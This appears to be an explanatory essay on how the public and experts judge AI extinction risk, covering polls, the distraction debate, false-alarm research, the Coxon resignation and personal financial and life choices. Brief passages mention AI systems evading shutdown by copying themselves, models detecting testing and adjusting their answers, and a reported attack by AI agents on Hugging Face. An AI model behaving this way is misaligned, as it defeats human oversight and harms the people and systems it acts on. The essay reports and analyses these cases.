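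The gap between 53 percent and half a percent is partly due to how the questions were asked. Respondents can call a risk likely without weighing it against other issues, but a question about the most important problem allows only one answer. Surveys that let people rate each problem separately fall in between. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) reports that in an April survey, 73 percent called the affordability of healthcare a very big problem and 66 percent said the same of inflation, so many people must have chosen both.

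Some worry about AI may also be counted under other categories. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27 percent of American workers feared that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. These workers might well name unemployment or the economy as the top problem. But this could explain only part of the gap, because fear of extinction does not obviously fit any of the usual answers.

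There is also reason to doubt that everyone who says "likely" means more than 50 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, members of the public gave only a 35 percent chance to the disaster that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, a definition that would include anything that destroyed humanity before then. Some respondents may expect humanity to be destroyed after 2050, and the two samples differ, but it is more plausible that many people use "somewhat likely" to express unease.

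Support for a pause varies with wording too. Three American results appeared in September 2026:

- The firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* gives the result in its title. Another 25 percent opposed the bill.
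- Public First let people choose between a pause to reduce risks and further development for the sake of significant benefits. In none of the six countries did more than 51 percent choose the pause.
- A poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The first question mentioned rules and a regulator, while the second mentioned the benefits that would be lost in a pause. A politician could cite either result as what the public wants.

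The public is also more pessimistic than the experts about AI in general. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56 percent of AI experts, but only 17 percent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, however, the public predicted slower progress than the experts on 71 percent of questions. So most people's fear of AI does not seem to come from expecting unusually fast progress.

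### Complacency, excessive concern or disagreement

None of these surveys can show whether the respondents are right, and agreement among answers is only weak evidence that they are. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the models' typical answer matched the median researcher's. But the models learned from human writing, including articles about these surveys, so their answers are closer to repetition than to independent evidence.

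Some members of the public appear too concerned. One in eight people in the Public First survey called the destruction of humanity almost certain, a probability far above the median estimate of any expert panel.

The case that complacency is widespread depends on comparing what people believe with what they do. Nearly three-quarters of the AI researchers wanted more safety research, which suggests that most of them think their field neglects it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the warnings of extinction but think governments invest far too little in protecting society from catastrophes that AI could make worse. The public's low ranking of AI is weaker evidence, because a voter who puts the cost of healthcare first may be setting priorities sensibly, and may expect somebody else to deal with AI. But elected officials respond to what decides votes, and half a percent gives them little reason to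 act on AI.

A low forecast of risk does not show that precautions are unnecessary, because the forecaster may assume they will be taken. A commenter on Hanania's essay noted that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their optimism depends on regulation and is not a reason to forgo it. A high forecast can be conditional on precautions not being taken, as Williams's 70 percent is.

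Some precautions cost so little that they are worth taking under many of the differing estimates of risk. A precaution that breaks even at a risk of 0.2 percent is worth its cost at the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 percent and the median researcher's 10 percent, but not at the 0.12 percent estimated by the sceptics in the 2023 study.

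## How people respond to warnings

A warning about AI can do harm even if no government acts on it, because the public and politicians have limited attention. According to the distraction argument, talk of existential risk draws attention and money away from harms AI already causes. *Nature* argued this in a 2023 editorial that Price quotes: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

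In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to a statement in which AI scientists and executives called for making the risk of extinction a global priority. They argued that such priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that most of the signatories probably believed runaway AI would require a scientific advance that nobody could predict. Meanwhile, they said, AI was already worsening inequality and helping governments and companies to restrict freedom. They asked why anyone should trust society to handle future dangers if it avoids "the hard work of addressing those that are already with us". They also feared that rules against rogue machines would strengthen the companies whose leaders had signed. They wanted extreme risks to remain part of the discussion without dominating it.

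A more practical version of the argument is that a legislator who spends half an hour with AI researchers will remember only a few points. Extinction will almost certainly be one of them, and it may displace a warning that biased models should not decide who gets a mortgage.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out as premises. Critics attribute four effects to talk of existential risk:

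- more hype about AI and more investment in it
- technology executives who dominate the policy debate and ask to regulate themselves
- companies that steer discussion towards future risks
- politicians who write laws for AI that does not yet exist.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Politicians have not neglected present harms. In September 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms lacks empirical support, although they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example,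 removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover by AI.

One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so they are not neutral observers. Their evidence that attention to present harms grew also does not rule out distraction, because interest in everything connected with AI grew after ChatGPT appeared. Even if coverage of those harms doubled, it might have tripled without the talk of extinction.

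### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about other harms. The three online experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten to sound like the *New York Times*, so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

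The table gives the difference between people who read about existential risk and the control group. An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Participants' judgement | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
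| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it occurs | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously without consistently lowering their concern about anything else. In every group of Study 3, participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 supports the distraction argument. It falls just short of statistical significance after the correction, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. Study 3's published figures imply a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as Study 2's unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

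The experiments show much less about institutions. Participants could rate extinction higher without rating bias lower, but a legislature that spends a day on extinction has one day less for everything else. Some of the experiments also had participants rank harms against each other, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their test of distraction on the separate ratings. Participants also answered right after reading five headlines, while critics of the debate worry about years of coverage. Testing the argument for governments and funders would require records of hearings, staff time and grants, and an estimate of how these institutions would have divided them without the warnings.

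Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the risk relates to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. If so, warnings of extinction probably divert little public energy from other causes, but they also do less for people who want precautions against extinction.

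### Smoke in the waiting room

Some people accept that a warning could be right but see no reason to act yet. Swoboda and colleagues examine two arguments for this attitude. One is that AI can cause a catastrophe only through human carelessness, ignorance or malice, so ordinary measures against those failings are enough and nobody needs to spend much on studying machine takeover. They reply that independent groups of researchers might jointly create a danger even if none of them behaves badly. A defender of the argument can call that carelessness too, but the claim becomes trivial if every mistake counts as a human failing. Working out which failings matter most may also require studying takeover scenarios.

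The other argument is that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice and turn the computers off. He has since become more worried, mainly about malicious use. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to shut it down. They think it is more promising to decide earlier not to build it, but this would require people to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop, and no leading company paused after the 2023 letter.

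Bibb Latané and John Darley's experiments on bystanders, published in 1968, give some reason to doubt that people who notice a danger will act on it. They invited male students to Columbia University for an interview, and smoke entered the waiting room through a wall vent while the students filled in a questionnaire. Of 24 students who waited alone, 18 reported the smoke within six minutes, when the experiment ended. Ten others each sat with two accomplices of the experimenters who ignored the smoke, and only one of the ten reported it. When three real participants waited together, somebody reported the smoke in only three of eight groups. If each participant had been as likely to report it as a student waiting alone, somebody would have done so in about 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³).

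The students who stayed gave harmless explanations for the smoke, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Latané and Darley thought that each student tried to look calm while he checked how the others were reacting, and took their calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. The groups were small. Fischer and colleagues' 2011 review of later experiments found that bystanders hold each other back less when a situation is clearly dangerous. Ambiguity therefore seems to be part of why people fail to act, and the evidence about advanced AI is ambiguous too.

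Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the experiment to AI in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that a fire alarm is often weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, and is useful mainly because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. He expected no such signal for AGI. After each advance, respected people would still be able to say that AGI was decades away, and anyone who showed alarm would still risk embarrassment. He concluded that people who wait until concern is socially safe will wait too long.

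Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She agreed that groups can freeze, which she called being "groupstruck", but doubted that they usually need an alarm to start acting. People often ignore real fire alarms and sometimes respond to dangers without one. The debate about AI also differs from the waiting room because it goes on for years, people can talk to each other, and many have already said publicly that they are worried. Concern can spread gradually through evidence and discussion, without any single event making it acceptable.

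One disagreement is about why people in groups do nothing. If embarrassment is the main cause, more evidence will not help much until somebody makes it respectable to act on. If people mainly treat others' calm as information, surveys and public statements showing that experts are worried should help. The smoke experiment cannot separate the two explanations, since the passive accomplices could have both embarrassed the students and misinformed them.

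### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Yudkowsky fears that people will wait for a signal that never comes. Others fear that people will hear so many warnings that they stop listening, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The best data on this second concern come from tornado warnings. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. The rate varies from place to place, so researchers can compare what happens when a tornado does arrive in areas with more or fewer false alarms.

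Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where more of the warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. However, earlier warnings saved lives, and the two effects were about equal. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

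Surveys of people's behaviour give mixed results:

- Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people in places with more false alarms thought the warnings less accurate, trusted the weather service less and were less ready to respond. Missed tornadoes also reduced trust.
- Trainor and colleagues (2015) found less protective action in counties with more false alarms, although residents' beliefs about the local rate did not match the real one.
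- Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the American southeast and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people took shelter. Most thought the warnings more accurate than they were.

In a laboratory study by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that sometimes predicted ice when none formed. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often participants followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

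False alarms therefore probably lead to some deaths, but people do not stop responding after just a few of them. The casualty figures come from real disasters, which makes them more persuasive than survey answers, but they could reflect differences between areas that Simmons and Sutter did not measure. Ripberger and colleagues' result about missed tornadoes matters for AI too, because an expert who keeps quiet to protect their reputation may lose it anyway if the danger is real.

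Research on tornado warnings is a weak guide to how people respond to warnings about extinction. Tornado warnings expire within about an hour, nearly all come from one agency, and a town may receive several a year, so people can learn from experience how often the agency is right. Warnings about AI come from hundreds of people who give different probabilities and dates, and many give no date. Someone who can't keep track of who predicted what may treat them all as one source, so that one researcher's failed prediction discredits the rest.

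Ten safe years should only slightly reduce people's confidence in a moderate forecast. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity within ten years or no chance at all. If ten years pass safely, their confidence in the 10 percent view should fall from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or 47 percent. With a warning of a 70 percent chance, their confidence should fall to 0.3/(0.3 + 1), or 23 percent. A speaker who gives a high probability and an early date therefore risks losing much more credibility. The road-salting experiment suggests that stating the probability helps listeners treat a warning sensibly, but headlines often leave it out. People who heard only that AI "could kill us all by 2030" may think the speaker has been proved wrong if 2030 passes safely.

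### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage in building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure, rather than fake. Coxon said his colleagues saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

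Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was right. He gave his own estimate of the risk and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence behave as intended, and was not clearly on track to find one.

Coxon's post had more than 170 million views within about a week, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, and he gave interviews to CNN, CBS and Fox News. Earlier resignations drew far less attention. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions about AGI. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril.

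That summer's AI security incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, had received much less coverage than Coxon did. Break-ins are everyday news, and nobody knew of any ordinary person hurt by the attack. A young researcher who leaves his job because he fears human extinction makes a simpler and more frightening story. Many safety advocates were also eager to talk to journalists once they had a news event to discuss.

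The incidents may still have contributed to the reaction. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In Lambert's view, the Hugging Face attack and AI's successes in mathematics dried the ground, and Coxon happened to strike the next match. This is plausible but hard to test with a single case, because almost any earlier event could be given the same role afterwards.

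The difference in coverage partly fits the distraction argument. The incidents were documented failures with fairly specific remedies, such as isolating AI agents better during tests, while Coxon offered a forecast about the future of humanity. Politicians who follow the headlines could easily concentrate on the forecast. But the forecast also brought the incidents to a wider audience, because Coxon cited them as evidence in an interview, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

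His post came closer to being a fire alarm than Yudkowsky had expected of any event. Legislators and celebrities discussed human extinction in public, and a reporter asked the actor Matt Damon about it. But people still did not agree that the danger was real, and being able to talk about it safely did not lead directly to action. A week after the post, Understanding AI noted that the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess and was unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the new year. Some company leaders did signal that they might slow down if their rivals did the same.

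### Sincere, mistaken or self-serving

People who heard Coxon and Hubinger could conclude that the two were sincere and right, sincere but wrong, or helping to promote the industry. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists three common versions of the last view. Companies might advertise the danger to suggest that an AI clever enough to kill everyone must also be clever enough for office work. They might want newspapers to write about extinction instead of plagiarism and water use. Or they might hope for rules that only a few large companies could satisfy (regulatory capture).

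The accusation of marketing fits Coxon poorly. Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and he left after four. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would benefit a little if alarming headlines made AI companies more valuable, but such headlines could equally make the companies less valuable by leading to strict regulation.

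Company leaders have more to gain, so their motives deserve closer attention. Alexander argues that many of them were worried long before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took part in a debate about the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said publicly that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. Alexander adds that independent experts are just as concerned, citing the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents are mostly academics. The survey shows that worry is common outside the companies, but academics have some stake too, since their field gains money and prestige when AI seems important.

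Swoboda and colleagues note that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down their dangers, so an industry that exaggerated its own would be unusual. They also mention a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to use fear as advertising would have little reason to stop employees from reporting those risks.

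This evidence is much weaker against a subtler version of the charge. An essay in the British magazine Prospect argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. If so, its leaders can be sincere and still profit from the attention. In the same essay, the linguist Emily Bender complains that the news media treat industry insiders as the experts and the industry's critics as mere sceptics. Internal plans to use fear in marketing would be stronger evidence of promotion, as would companies supporting only rules that hurt their competitors.

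TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* accepts that Coxon meant what he wrote but argues that such warnings still inflate the claims of companies selling AI. A sincere warning could work as an advertisement to customers and investors, but nobody has shown how large that effect is.

A sincere speaker can still be wrong. People can easily share a mistake when they work together, read the same forecasts and choose their employer partly because they expect superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, can reject the forecasts of extinction without accusing anyone of lying. The table shows what an observer would expect under each reading.

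| Observation | If sincere and right | If sincere and wrong | If self-serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker held the view before having a financial stake | Likely | Likely | Less likely |
| The speaker gives up money to say it | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| The speaker's company backs only rules that burden rivals | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Independent testers find systems that copy themselves and evade shutdown | Likely | Unlikely | Depends on whether the claim is true |
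| Safety methods keep working as systems become more capable | Less likely | Likely | Depends on whether the claim is true |

Some of what Coxon and Hubinger said deserves more trust than the rest. Coxon told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, according to The Free Press Journal. He was worried about where the industry was heading, which he could only forecast. Other researchers can check his claim that advanced models now detect when someone is testing them and take this into account in their answers. Hubinger is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for controlling a superintelligence, but his job gives him no comparable way to measure the probability of extinction.

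A speaker's motive affects how much an unsupported statement is worth, which a simple calculation shows. Suppose a listener puts the probability of a danger at 2 percent. An expert would issue a warning with a probability of 90 percent if the danger were real and 30 percent if it were not. After hearing the warning, the listener should raise the estimate to

(0.02 × 0.9)/(0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3), or about 5.8 percent.

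If the listener then learns that the expert had a 90 percent chance of issuing the warning whether or not the danger was real, perhaps because warnings sell products, the warning contains no information. The listener's estimate should return to 2 percent but not fall below it, because exposing a bad motive removes a reason to believe in the danger without providing evidence against it.

People who offer reassurance about AI can also have a commercial interest in the public's confidence. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who says he is not worried about extinction, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Nick Clegg was a senior executive at Meta, another large developer, when he dismissed many predictions about AI as speculative. Their arguments could still be correct. Listeners can discount unsupported claims from people with a stake on either side and check the evidence those people offer.

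## Careers, savings and worry

People who believe AI may cause a catastrophe can rarely do much to prevent it, because an ordinary person's savings or choice of job hardly changes the probability. In practice, they have to decide how to plan their lives around a risk that other people control.

### Saving for old age

In September 2026 The Irish Times asked why anyone should invest in a pension if AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone before the next football World Cup. The forecast behind the question, made by a researcher, covered ten years rather than four. A few people do save less because of AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he does not save for retirement because he does not expect the world to be around. Such anecdotes do not show how common this is.

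Better evidence comes from people whose life expectancy changed. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish collected several studies in a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. After a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment, also in Malawi, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. A few Cold War studies found that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, but Chow and colleagues consider this evidence much weaker. None of these studies shows how much a 10 percent risk should change a pension contribution.

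Consider a 35-year-old who earns $60,000 a year and would put 15 percent of it into a pension if AI posed no danger. Assume that she has no other retirement income and that each 1 percent rise in spending is worth the same to her, however much she already spends. The best share to save, s, then satisfies

s/(1 − s) = k × q × m.

The weight she gives to retirement is k. She would save 15 percent if there were no danger, so k is 15/85, or about 0.176. Her chance of escaping an AI catastrophe is q, which falls from 1 to 0.9. The last term, m, is how much an extra dollar will matter to her in retirement, compared with an ordinary future in which she has saved the same amount.

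| The other 90 percent of cases | m | Best contribution | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| She needs a pension as much as people do now | 1 | 13.7% | 8,200 |
| AI makes most necessities cheap | 0.5 | 7.4% | 4,400 |
| AI destroys her wages and she lives on savings | 2 | 24.1% | 14,500 |

The risk of catastrophe alone lowers her contribution by only 1.3 percentage points. If money matters 11 percent more in the futures she survives, she should keep her contribution the same. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models one reason money might matter more: a household's share of the income from AI depends on how much wealth it holds when the technology arrives.

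She may also think several futures are possible. Suppose she assigns 60 of the 90 percentage points to an ordinary future, 15 to one so abundant that savings are worthless, and 15 to one of hardship in which each dollar matters three times as much. Her best contribution is then 15.6 percent, slightly more than if AI posed no danger.

Acting as if catastrophe were certain is a much worse mistake than ignoring the risk. With m = 1, keeping her contribution at 15 percent costs her the equivalent of less than 0.1 percent of her present spending, while cutting it to 2 percent costs the equivalent of 16 percent. If she stops contributing for ten years and then resumes, she can spend $9,000 more in each of those years, but if no catastrophe happens she will have about $186,000 less at 65, assuming her savings earn 3 percent a year after inflation.

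GZERO Media advises readers to keep saving for retirement because it doubts that AI will destroy the world. A reader who accepts the 10 percent forecast should usually follow the same advice.

### What interest rates show

If many investors expected AI to transform or destroy the world, their decisions about saving should affect interest rates. Chow and colleagues proposed this as a test of what financial markets believe. It rests on a standard equation,

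r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The rate at which people discount the future is ρ, which includes their chance of dying before it arrives. Economic growth is g, and σ measures how much people prefer steady spending to a sudden rise.

People who expect to die soon have no reason to save, and people who expect to be far richer have little reason, because an extra dollar is worth more to them now than it will be later. Both groups save less and borrow more, so real interest rates rise. If people discount the future by 1 percent a year and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, a rise in growth from 2 to 30 percent a year raises the real interest rate from 3 to 31 percent. A 10 percent risk of extinction spread evenly over ten years adds only about one percentage point. Share prices are a poorer test of whether investors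 expect either outcome, since growth could raise them while the prospect of extinction would lower them.

At the end of 2022 the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues compared this with the rate from a model based on a well-known forecast of AI progress, which implied a 45 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043. They assumed that such AI had a 15 percent chance of causing extinction and an 85 percent chance of raising growth to 30 percent a year. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent without transformative AI. They concluded that either such AI was further away than the forecast implied or investors were making an enormous mistake.

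The test is much better at detecting confidence than moderate worry. A 50 percent chance of transformative AI within five years would have raised the model's rate by 13 percentage points, an obvious change. A 10 percent chance by 2043 would have raised it by only half a point, which ordinary economic news can easily obscure. The rate is also a poor guide to which outcome investors expect. When Chow and colleagues changed the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from 0 to 100 percent, the rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

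*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version, added evidence from inflation-linked bonds and from forecasts of inflation in 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. But the data include no growth rates close to 30 percent, and no comparable record exists for changes in the risk of extinction.

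Real interest rates have since risen. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75 percent. He said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still far below what it would be if investors shared Silicon Valley's expectations. By 23 November the rate was 3.19 percent, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026).

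The rise of about 1.6 points since 2022 is larger than the 1.1 points that Chow and colleagues' model gives for a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043, but more ordinary causes could explain it. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for all of 2025, while governments were also borrowing heavily. Hindustan Times' *Governments are making a dangerous bet on the AI boom* also cites persistent inflation and geopolitical risk. Dolan thinks, in *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world*, that investors may also be starting to expect faster productivity growth. That would fit the theory, but it is a much weaker expectation than explosive growth or extinction.

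More direct evidence seems to contradict the theory. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US bond yields around leading companies' releases of new models on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were statistically significant only for releases that coincided with Metaculus forecasters moving their expected date for general AI earlier.

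In a standard model, this would mean that good news about AI led investors to expect slower consumption growth or to think extinction and limitless abundance less likely. Andrews and Farboodi offer other explanations. The gains from AI may go to wealthy households that save much of their income, or faster growth may make US government debt safer. Their results suggest that investors take AI seriously, but don't show what investors expect it to do.

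Interest rates may be low even when growth is very fast. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. This can happen if the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to miss out on the gains.

Markets may also misprice the danger because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will end. An investor who bets on rising interest rates profits only if others become worried while there is still time to spend the winnings. Chow and colleagues accept that a sudden catastrophe could prevent this, but point out that people who expect extinction can borrow instead. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction next year should expect to repay only $5 of a $10 interest-free loan. But most households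 cannot borrow much at the rates governments pay, so a worried minority has limited influence on prices.

Insurance prices give little more guidance. According to *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* in the Hindustan Times, insurers struggle to price dangers with so little history, and several large firms have asked regulators to let them exclude these dangers from coverage. Investors seem to price milder dangers, however. Fear of AI-enabled hacking has helped shares in the security company CrowdStrike more than double in six months.

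### Leaving a degree or a career

Most reports of people changing their plans because of AI are anecdotes. Forbes reported in 2025 that a student, Alice Blair, had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared that AGI might kill her before she graduated, and had gone to work for the Center for AI Safety. A columnist in Mint wrote that a friend, a tenured professor of mathematics, is taking a year off to study AI safety. He worries about the future of his profession now that OpenAI has published 722 mathematical manuscripts.

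The closest data concern Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to about 60 years. Chow and colleagues cite a finding that people who learn early that they carry the gene are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A 10 percent risk from AI should have a much smaller effect, because carriers face a far more certain outcome.

If a 10 percent risk is spread evenly over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe in a student's last two years is about 2 percent. Fear of dying before graduation is therefore a weak reason to leave. A stronger reason would be an offer of work that makes AI safer and cannot wait, or good evidence that the degree prepares students for jobs that will disappear. Even then, taking a leave of absence does less harm than dropping out if the forecast is wrong. The professor can presumably return to his post after a year.

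### Having children

Most of the evidence on whether fear of AI keeps people from having children is also personal testimony. Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote an essay in 2024 about raising three children while expecting AI to transform the world, and asked what she should do differently as a parent.

Research on other dangers suggests that fear can affect whether people have children. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, Hickman and colleagues found that about 39 percent were hesitant to have children because of climate change, though some of them will have children anyway. Raschky and Wang used American birth records to study the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They concluded that people have more children when they face a high risk of dying, but fewer when they expect to survive and live through the aftermath. If that applies to AI, fear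 of unemployment or disorder might reduce births more than fear of extinction does.

People also disagree about the ethics of having children. Some think it wrong to bring a child into a world with a one-in-ten chance of ending within a decade. Others reply that people in earlier centuries had children when far more than one in ten died young, although they had much less control over whether to become parents. A 25-year-old loses little by waiting for better evidence, but a 40-year-old who waits five years may lose the chance to have children, whatever happens with AI.

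### Speaking up at work

Employees of AI companies may be able to reduce the risk by reporting what they know, but they bear most of the resulting harm themselves. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) compiled a dataset of large American corporate frauds. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that employee said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. The figure leaves out people who raised a concern quietly and had it resolved.

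Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth by refusing. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back shares from former employees who refused to sign. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

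These cases make silence look sensible for the individual. But when colleagues stay silent for the same reason, outsiders have less information about a danger they also face.

### Research on anxiety about AI

Psychologists have begun to measure how much AI worries people, but most of their work concerns ordinary uses of AI. A widely used questionnaire by Wang and Wang has 21 items on four kinds of anxiety: having to learn about AI, losing work to it, AI being misused or getting out of control, and humanlike machines. Someone who has never thought about extinction can score highly because they are anxious about taking a software course.

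In a 2024 study of 300 people by Alkhalifah and colleagues, published in *Frontiers in Psychiatry*, 96 percent of participants reported a fear of death connected with AI and 93 percent reported anxiety about meaninglessness. These percentages are far higher than those in national polls, but the sample was small and did not represent any country's population. People can also agree with a statement about death in a questionnaire without having an anxiety disorder. Participants answered the questionnaire only once, so the results can't show whether AI caused their anxiety or whether anxious people worry about AI as they do about other things.

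A better measure of harm is whether worry interferes with sleep, work or relationships. In a survey by Hickman and colleagues, more than 45 percent of young people said their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives. Similar surveys about AI, repeated over time, would show whether frightening news causes lasting distress or a few bad days. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that fear can also paralyse people or make them hand power to whoever promises safety, but she offers no measurements to support this judgement.

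### The costs to concerned communities

People who worry about AI often work, live and socialise with others who share the worry. This gives them support and makes the subject easier to discuss, but can also make it hard to rest. If every month might matter, a holiday or a hobby can seem irresponsible. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops for many of these people, wrote in 2020 that some became disoriented and lost touch with common sense when they began to take the risk seriously. This is an insider's impression, and nobody has measured how often it happens.

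Members of a close community may also adopt each other's forecasts. In 2022, 91 readers of two online forums popular with these communities answered a survey about whose views on AI timelines they relied on. Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who then worked for the same funder, were among the most common answers. Relying on someone who has studied a question is reasonable, but 50 people who rely on the same forecast provide little more evidence than one. The pressure to conform is stronger when friends, landlords and employers belong to the same group, since a member who changes their mind may lose friends, housing or a job.

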